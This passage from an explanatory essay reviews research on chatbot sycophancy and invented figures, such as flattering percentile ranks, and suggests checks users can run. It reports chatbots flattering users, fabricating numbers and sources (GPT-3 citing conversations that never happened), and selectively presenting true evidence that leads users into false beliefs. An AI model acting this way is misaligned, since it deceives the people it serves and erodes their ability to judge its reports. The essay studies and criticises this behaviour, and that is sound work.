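The strongest evidence linking the two faults comes from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer, with more empathy and validation, while keeping the content the same. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, on the rewritten replies.

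The researchers tested the original and warm models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories. The paper's summary says that warmth raised error rates by 10 to 30 percentage points. The averages in its results are near or below the bottom of that range:

| Question | Extra errors from warm models |
|---|---|
| Plain question | 7.4 points |
| The user also expresses sadness | 11.9 points |
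| The user also states a wrong belief | 11.0 points |
| The user states a wrong belief and expresses emotion | 12.1 points |

The first row is the most relevant to invented figures because the warm models made more mistakes even when the questions contained no false claim to agree with and no feelings to protect.

Almost any extra training can make a model worse, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but that didn't explain the difference, because an increase of 7.0 points remained after adjusting for length. Just instructing models to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

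The comparison of warm and cold training is strong evidence that something about the warm style caused the errors, but it is less clear what. GPT-4o wrote the training replies, and the researchers compared only 50 of them with the originals by hand. If GPT-4o also made replies vaguer or less accurate when it made them warmer, the models could have learned that too.

GPT-4o also graded the answers, although the researchers checked a sample of its grades against human ones. The main analysis mostly left out replies in which a model said it couldn't answer, so some of the extra errors might come from warm models attempting questions that the originals declined.

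Warmth is also broader than praise, since a friendly reply to someone who is grieving needn't flatter them. None of the questions asked how the user ranked, so the experiment supports a link between the two faults but doesn't measure invented ranks.

### The case for separate faults

One could reasonably object that sycophancy and hallucination are different problems that sometimes occur in the same sentence. Kalai and colleagues can explain a wrong birthday without appealing to any preference for praise, and the story ChatGPT invented about Arve Hjalmar Holmen was deeply unflattering.

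Researchers often treat praise and invention separately. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) included sycophancy and hallucination among six traits that a model can pick up from bad training data. For each trait, they compared the model's average internal activity when it displayed the trait with its activity when it did the opposite. The difference gave them a separate pattern for each trait, which they could then measure or add to the model's activity.

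Traits with separate patterns can still be related, just as height and weight are different measurements that tend to rise together. In the main experiments, which concerned an "evil" persona, some prompts asking for sycophancy gave partial protection against learning the persona, while others gave almost none. This hints that traits can interact, but it is too indirect to show much about sycophancy and hallucination.

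The warmth experiments support the objection in one respect. Nearly all the warm models did as well as the originals on a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge and on a math test. Their knowledge was generally intact, but they used it less reliably in conversation. A person can give a wrong answer because they don't know a fact or because they won't contradict a friend, and these problems need different remedies.

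It seems best to treat praise and invention as separate faults that the same question can trigger. A user who asks "How do I compare with your other users?" is requesting a fact the model doesn't have, and the question also suggests that the user would like good news. A model that tends to guess can respond with an invented number, and if it also tends to please users, that number can be a high one.

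A fairly simple experiment could check this. Researchers would ask warm and cold versions of the same model how hundreds of users rank, and record how often each version gave a number and how high the numbers were. If the warm version gave higher numbers but not more often, flattery would only be raising guesses the model would have made anyway. If it also gave numbers more often, flattery would be causing some of the invention too.

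### Reducing invention

Developers can get a model to guess less by changing how they score it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, with four leading models and the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. They used a safeguard in which the model answers twice and checks whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one. Otherwise, it declines to answer.

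The published scores imply these results, rounded to the nearest point:

| Model | Right, no safeguard | Wrong, no safeguard | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed a third of Claude's wrong answers and about two-thirds of the other models'. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

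The researchers then stated the scoring rule in each question, including the credit for declining. Under these rules, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty they tried. When there was no penalty, they told the model to choose the better of its two answers instead of declining. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero when a wrong answer lost three or nine points, even though the question stated the penalty. The models would have scored higher by declining every question.

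This safeguard might not stop an invented rank. Comparing drafts catches guesses that vary, but flattering guesses may all be wrong in the same direction. A chatbot declines to answer if one draft has "top 1%" and the other "top 20%", but if sycophancy pushes both to "top 1%", the drafts match and the user sees the number.

### Reducing sycophancy

A short instruction can greatly reduce sycophancy. When Keough added a paragraph telling Gemini to put truth ahead of agreement and to challenge false premises, the average sycophancy score for prompts that demanded praise fell from 3.27 to 1.28, close to the minimum of 1. A longer instruction that made the model work through several steps was less effective in seven of the eight versions.

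All of Keough's prompts were designed to tempt the model into sycophancy, so the audit can't show whether the instruction also makes Gemini withhold deserved praise. A developer would need to test the instruction on good work too.

Other methods act during training, including inoculation prompting, which Grant and colleagues studied. If the training data contain sycophantic replies, the developer adds to each example an instruction to be sycophantic, then removes the instruction after training. Because the instruction already accounts for the flattery, the model is less likely to learn flattery as its normal behavior.

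In a small Qwen model, ordinary training on sycophantic replies produced a sycophancy score of 94.1 out of 100. Adding one fixed instruction during training, a method called inoculation, lowered the score to an average of 5.6 across nine versions of the instruction. The score was 41.1 when the researchers drew at random from three instructions, so the effect depends heavily on how the instruction is given. Inoculation also reduced hallucination learned from bad data.

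In the tests with the "evil" persona, the method's strongest settings also stopped the model from learning a harmless habit in the same data, writing in capital letters. A developer who used this method against flattery might stop the model from learning something useful too.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest rebalancing preference data to include enough cases where the user needs correcting. They also suggest leaving a user's profile out of the context when a question calls for a factual correction. For example, a chatbot doesn't need to know that someone loves philosophy to explain that it can't calculate their percentile. Ibrahim and colleagues propose training on replies that disagree kindly, as a good therapist would, but they haven't tested whether this preserves both warmth and accuracy.

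### How recent models score

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on messages designed to cause inappropriate agreement. Without a profile, the rate of such agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models. Adding the profile increased the rate for every model, but by only 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus, compared with 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A very low rate is therefore possible, at least on this test.

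A Gemini model did the grading and matched the majority of human raters on 92% of the 299 replies used to check it. When the true rate is as low as 0.18%, even occasional grading errors could change the ranking of the best models.

None of the 14 is as recent as GPT-6 Astra. The 2% hallucination rate OpenAI published for Astra comes from a different test than the SimpleQA results for GPT-5, so the two can't be compared. Astra's rate also doesn't measure flattery. A model that rarely gets facts wrong could still tell nearly everyone who asks that they have an exceptional mind.

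## Why readers believe invented figures, and which checks expose them

People readily believed flattering descriptions of themselves long before chatbots existed. The best-known demonstration is in psychologist Bertram Forer's *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949). Forer gave 39 students a questionnaire about their hobbies, reading and ambitions, and a week later handed each a typed personality sketch with their name on it. The sketches were identical, and most of their 13 statements came from a newsstand astrology book.

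The students rated the sketch from 0 to 5 on how well it described them. The average was 4.3, and 34 of the 39 gave it a 4 or 5. All but one agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves, and 34 agreed that they were independent thinkers who "do not accept others' statements without satisfactory proof".

The Barnum effect, named after the circus owner P. T. Barnum, is people's tendency to accept vague, general statements as accurate descriptions of their own personalities.

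The students came to trust the questionnaire as well as the sketch. One student accepted only five of the statements and rated the sketch 2, but still rated the questionnaire 4. Similarly, a chatbot's user may believe a rank that is based on no evidence because a few of the chatbot's other remarks seem true.

Forer said his demonstration showed gullibility. In *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (1985), a review of later experiments, Dickson and Kelly object that people accept many of these statements because the statements are true of them. The students' mistake was to think the sketch set them apart. The review also found that people usually rate a profile as more accurate if the researcher says it is specifically for them, and that they prefer favorable profiles. But some of that preference may be reasonable, since "generally cheerful" is probably true of more people than "generally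 miserable".

The effect also occurs when the description supposedly comes from a computer. In *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions*, people answered dummy personality questions and received identical reports from a fictitious algorithm. They rated its accuracy at an average of 6.71 on a scale from 1 to 9.

In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) gave 238 people made-up predictions about their investing. The predictions supposedly came from AI, astrology or personality psychology, and were positive for half the participants and negative for the rest. People rated the AI predictions as more valid than the astrological ones by 0.66 points on a seven-point scale. They rated negative predictions 1.19 points lower than positive ones, whatever the supposed source. The researchers found no evidence that more analytical thinkers were harder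 to convince.

Unlike Forer's statements, a claim like "top 1%" can't be true of everybody. But chatbots often combine the two kinds of claim. ChatGPT told the user on the Hugging Face forum that they were a nonlinear thinker, which many people would accept about themselves, and then that only a few hundred people were like them.

### Precise numbers and long explanations

A precise number probably makes this kind of description more convincing. When people give a figure like 2.3%, someone has usually counted something, so readers can reasonably take precision as a sign of measurement. That inference fails with a chatbot, which can write "2.3%" as easily as "very few" without counting anything.

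Real precision requires a lot of data. If a researcher estimates a share p from a random sample of n people, the typical sampling error is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Distinguishing the top 2.3% from the top 2.4% would require an error of about 0.05 percentage points or less, which takes scores from about 90,000 people.

Forer's sketch contained no numbers, so it can't show how much more believable a number makes a compliment. An experiment could give three groups the same compliment, worded as "very rare", "top 2%" or "top 2.3%", and ask each group how likely it is that someone measured this.

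There is good evidence about long explanations. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with a language model's answers and asked them to estimate how likely each answer was to be right. In one experiment, they varied the length of the explanation. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. Some replies gave only the answer and a statement of confidence.

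People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this by how often a person rated a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. People scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, which isn't a meaningful difference.

The models' own internal probabilities did much better, at about 75% to 78%. People reading the models' ordinary explanations managed about 60%, so most of that information didn't reach them. The researchers could narrow the gap by selecting replies whose wording matched the internal probability, such as "I am not sure" when it was low.

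These were older models answering exam and trivia questions, but the result is a reason for caution about invented ranks too. ChatGPT's five-step calculation for the user it called "singular" was much longer than a bare "one in 100 million" but no better supported.

### What other users hear

Forer had his students sit two seats apart so they couldn't see one another's sketches. After collecting the ratings, he read out the first statement and asked who had something similar. Every hand went up and the class burst out laughing.

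Chatbot users rarely get to compare replies, so they can't tell how many other people receive the same compliment. Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot whether they are in the top 1% on some real measure, and 100 of them are. If it says yes to all 100 and to half of the other 9,900, then 5,050 people hear that they are in the top 1%, and each has about a 2% chance of being there.

If the chatbot says yes to only a tenth of the others, 1,090 people hear it and the chance rises to about 9%. In general, if b is the share of people who really are in the group and f is the share of the others who hear the same thing:

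chance that the claim is true = b ÷ (b + f × (1 − b))

| Share of the others who also hear "top 1%" | Chance that it is true |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% |

So a chatbot that made this mistake with only one in a hundred ordinary users would still be wrong about half the people it congratulated.

The table's figures apply to a user picked at random from the group. Someone with other evidence should start from a different number. If a good competition result already gives a person a 20% chance of being in the top 1%, a yes from the chatbot that also says yes to half of the people outside the top 1% raises that chance to 33%, so most of the 33% comes from the competition result.

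### How sycophantic replies affect trust and conviction

Flattery may also make people trust the chatbot more. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this with 11 models and 2,405 participants in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March). They looked at advice about personal conflicts, and counted a reply as sycophantic if it endorsed what the user had done.

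In their Science article, Cheng, Lee and colleagues report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* took this to mean that a model is "49 percent more likely" than a human to affirm the user, but the gap is in percentage points. A table in the researchers' 2025 preprint shows that on general advice questions, human replies affirmed the user 39.1% of the time and the models 77% to 94%. The models averaged about 87%, which is more than twice the human rate and 48 points above it. That matches the gap in the Science article for these questions.

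These rates leave out replies that took no explicit position, which were the majority for humans and for every model. When all replies are counted, two of the models explicitly affirmed users about as rarely as humans did.

The researchers then ran three experiments. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table compares people who got approving replies with those who got disapproving ones:

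| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a reply, friendly or neutral in style | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Reading a reply, labeled as from a human or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

In the first and third experiments, people also trusted the approving AI's competence 6% to 8% more and its morals 6% to 9% more. They were 13% more inclined to use it again.

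In the second experiment, people who believed the reply came from an AI trusted it less, but it changed their judgment about as much as a "human" reply did. People also didn't seem to notice the bias. The preprint reports that 7% of comments on the approving AI called it objective or something similar, compared with 8% for the disapproving one.

The experiments' main limitation is the lack of a neutral chatbot. In the live chats, the researchers instructed the disapproving chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The differences therefore combine the effects of approval and criticism, and we can't tell how much each contributed. Cheng and colleagues report that people often took neutral replies as approval.

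The experiments also concerned people's behavior, not their abilities, and each lasted one short session. They show that approval can increase people's trust in a chatbot and their confidence in themselves, but not how strongly people believe an invented percentile.

### How a perfectly logical user can go wrong

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* that careful users can fall for this too. Their evidence is a simulation, published in February, in which the user is an ideal Bayesian, meaning someone who updates their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

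The user and a chatbot discuss a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. The user starts out undecided, at 50%. In each of 100 rounds, the user states an opinion, choosing it at random in proportion to their current belief. The chatbot then receives two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it. It makes a claim about one of them, and the user updates:

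new odds = old odds × (chance of this report if the answer is yes ÷ chance if the answer is no)

Each report therefore multiplies or divides the odds by 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4). The user becomes 99% sure of the wrong answer, which the researchers call a catastrophic delusional spiral, once misleading reports outnumber correct ones by 12.

An impartial chatbot reports one piece of evidence at random and almost never causes a spiral. A sycophantic one makes whatever claim best supports the opinion the user just stated, even if it must invent the evidence. The researchers varied how often the chatbot was sycophantic and ran 10,000 conversations at each setting. Even when it was sycophantic in only 10% of rounds, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. When it was sycophantic in every round, half of the users became convinced of the wrong answer.

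The researchers then stopped the chatbot from inventing anything but still let it choose which of its two facts to mention. This made spirals less common but didn't eliminate them. If the user has just stated the wrong opinion, an impartial chatbot would report evidence for it 40% of the time. A sycophantic one can do so whenever at least one of its two facts supports that opinion, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). The user then hears mostly support for the wrong answer, although every report is true and most of the evidence points the other way.

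A chatbot could inflate a user's self-image without inventing any figures if it mentioned the user's real rank in messages sent and a clever question they asked last month, but left out the mistakes they have made since.

This first user is logical but wrongly assumes that the chatbot is impartial. The researchers also simulated a user who knows the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates from its replies how often it is. Spirals became much rarer but still occurred. If the chatbot could invent evidence, the risk was greatest when it was sycophantic only some of the time, because the user soon recognized constant flattery. With this user, the chatbot that stuck to facts was more effective at causing spirals than the one that invented evidence, perhaps because selective truths are harder to detect.

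Chandra and colleagues say the simulation sets an upper limit on how well people can resist a sycophantic chatbot. That is true only of people as isolated as the simulated user, who hears about the question only from the chatbot. Real people can look things up and talk to friends, but they may also enjoy the flattery. In *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots to tell their fortunes, 17 participants noticed that the replies catered to their expectations. They largely accepted this, and two welcomed it.

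### Why "Are you sure?" is a weak check

The easiest check is to ask the chatbot whether it is sure. But its earlier claim is still in the context, along with whatever led to it, and the same tendency to please can shape the second answer. The chatbot may confirm the claim if the user sounds excited and apologize if the user sounds suspicious, which is why Brooks learned so little from his many reality checks.

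When a user asks a chatbot whether its claim is true, a yes is useful only if the chatbot confirms true claims more often than false ones. Suppose a claim has a 9% chance of being true, and the chatbot confirms 90% of its true claims and 80% of its false ones. A yes then raises the chance only to about 10%. A retraction is more informative because it lowers the chance to about 5%, but this chatbot retracts only one in five of its false claims.

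Asking a model about its own answers can sometimes help. Steyvers and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini, in a separate step, whether its proposed answers to trivia questions were true. The probability it gave to "true" separated right answers from wrong ones much better than chance. But the researchers read that probability directly, which users usually can't do. The model had also learned a lot about trivia in training, whereas it has no data on where a private user ranks.

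### Asking for the source and the comparison group

A more useful check is to ask what the chatbot measured, which people it compared the user with, and where those people's scores came from. The honest answer will often be that no such data exist.

A chatbot that invents a figure may also invent a source for it. When a user asked GPT-3 how it knew their IQ was 181, it cited a million conversations that had never happened. An invented source can leave the user worse off, because longer explanations make people more confident in an answer whether or not it is right. The user therefore has to open the source and find the figure in it. The source should also describe the same measure and population as the chatbot's claim.

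When a description contains no number, users can ask how many other people it would fit. Dickson and Kelly discuss experiments in which students rated a general profile as accurate but, when asked directly, recognized that it didn't describe them as unique. In other experiments, people rated such profiles as truer of themselves than of people in general. Dickson and Kelly suggest that people may separate accuracy from uniqueness only when a question prompts them to.

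### A fresh chat with memory off

Opening a new chat removes the earlier conversation, and turning memory off removes the stored notes. Standing instructions can also carry flattery into the new chat, so the user should turn those off too.

Turning memory off removes one source of sycophancy, since the models Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested were more often too quick to agree when they had a profile of the user. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that personalized replies contained more emotional validation in six of nine models, but that in eight of the nine they were also more likely to challenge how users framed their problems. Turning memory off could therefore remove some useful criticism along with the flattery.

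It also doesn't reverse the effects of weeks of use on the user. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked chatbots for advice daily for five days, with or without personalization. Several changes in how they interacted with the chatbots came mainly from repeated exposure rather than personalization.

An empty chat is most useful for testing how freely a chatbot compliments users. With memory off and no earlier messages, the chatbot has almost no information about the user. If it still gives a high rank when asked "How do I compare with your other users?", it must have invented that rank, and the rank it gave in the original chat deserves little trust either.

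A few modest answers don't prove that a chatbot doesn't invent flattering figures. If ten fresh chats produce no flattering rank, the true rate could still be as high as about 26%, because at that rate ten chats in a row would produce none about 5% of the time. An empty chat also contains nothing to praise, so testing this way may understate how often the chatbot flatters people who have shared their work. A better test would have several friends submit their own work and compare the replies.

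### Presenting the work as a stranger's

A user can also submit their work as someone else's. If the chatbot calls an essay brilliant when the user claims it but ordinary when the user attributes it to a stranger, the difference comes from the framing.

The harsher verdict may be as arbitrary as the kinder one, though, particularly if the user hints at dislike by writing something like "A colleague keeps boasting about this". Dana Calacci, who studies the social impact of AI, told Scientific American that models are very sensitive to superficial changes in a question. The magazine also mentions a study in which changing the pronouns or tone of a description of a conflict could reverse a model's advice.

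A safer check is for the user to mix their essay with four others of known quality, remove the names, and ask the chatbot to rank all five with reasons. They should then repeat this in new chats with the essays in a different order. If their essay comes first once and fourth the next time, the chatbot isn't judging its quality reliably. If it comes first every time, that is some evidence it is better than those four, but it doesn't show where the essay would rank among everyone's.

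### Asking another model

A second model can catch an error that the first has been building on for weeks, as Gemini eventually did for Brooks. This check works best if the user asks for the strongest reasons for and against the idea without revealing whose idea it is or the first model's response.

How much a second opinion adds depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Take the chatbot that says "top 1%" to a tenth of the people who aren't, so that the claim has a 9% chance of being true. Suppose a second model also says it to everyone who is in the top 1%:

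| How often the second model repeats the first one's false claims | Chance that the claim is true if both make it |
|---|---|
| 10%, as if their errors were unrelated | 50% |
| 60% | 14% |
| 100% | 9% |

Models probably share many errors, because they learn from similar text and developers train them in similar ways. In responses that took a position, all 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested affirmed users far more often than humans did. Disagreement between two models is therefore more informative than agreement. It shows that the user needs better evidence, though it doesn't show which model is right.

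### Tests outside the chat

The strongest checks have results that don't depend on what a chatbot writes. Someone who wants to know their IQ can take a standard test, and someone with a new method for packing knapsacks can run it on published problems with known answers. Deciding beforehand what would count as failure makes it harder for the user or the chatbot to explain away a bad result.

Someone who understands the subject can spot problems the user can't, such as a program that prints "success" whatever happens. That person should see the work itself, because a chatbot's summary may repeat the claims being checked.

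Personality descriptions can be tested this way too. Forer argued that a person's agreement with a description proves little unless the description also distinguishes them from other people. Five friends could each have a chatbot describe them, remove names and obvious clues such as jobs, and shuffle the results. Each then picks the description that fits best. If the descriptions are interchangeable, about one of the five will pick their own by chance. If all five do, the descriptions contain real information about them, but this doesn't show that any of them is one in a million.
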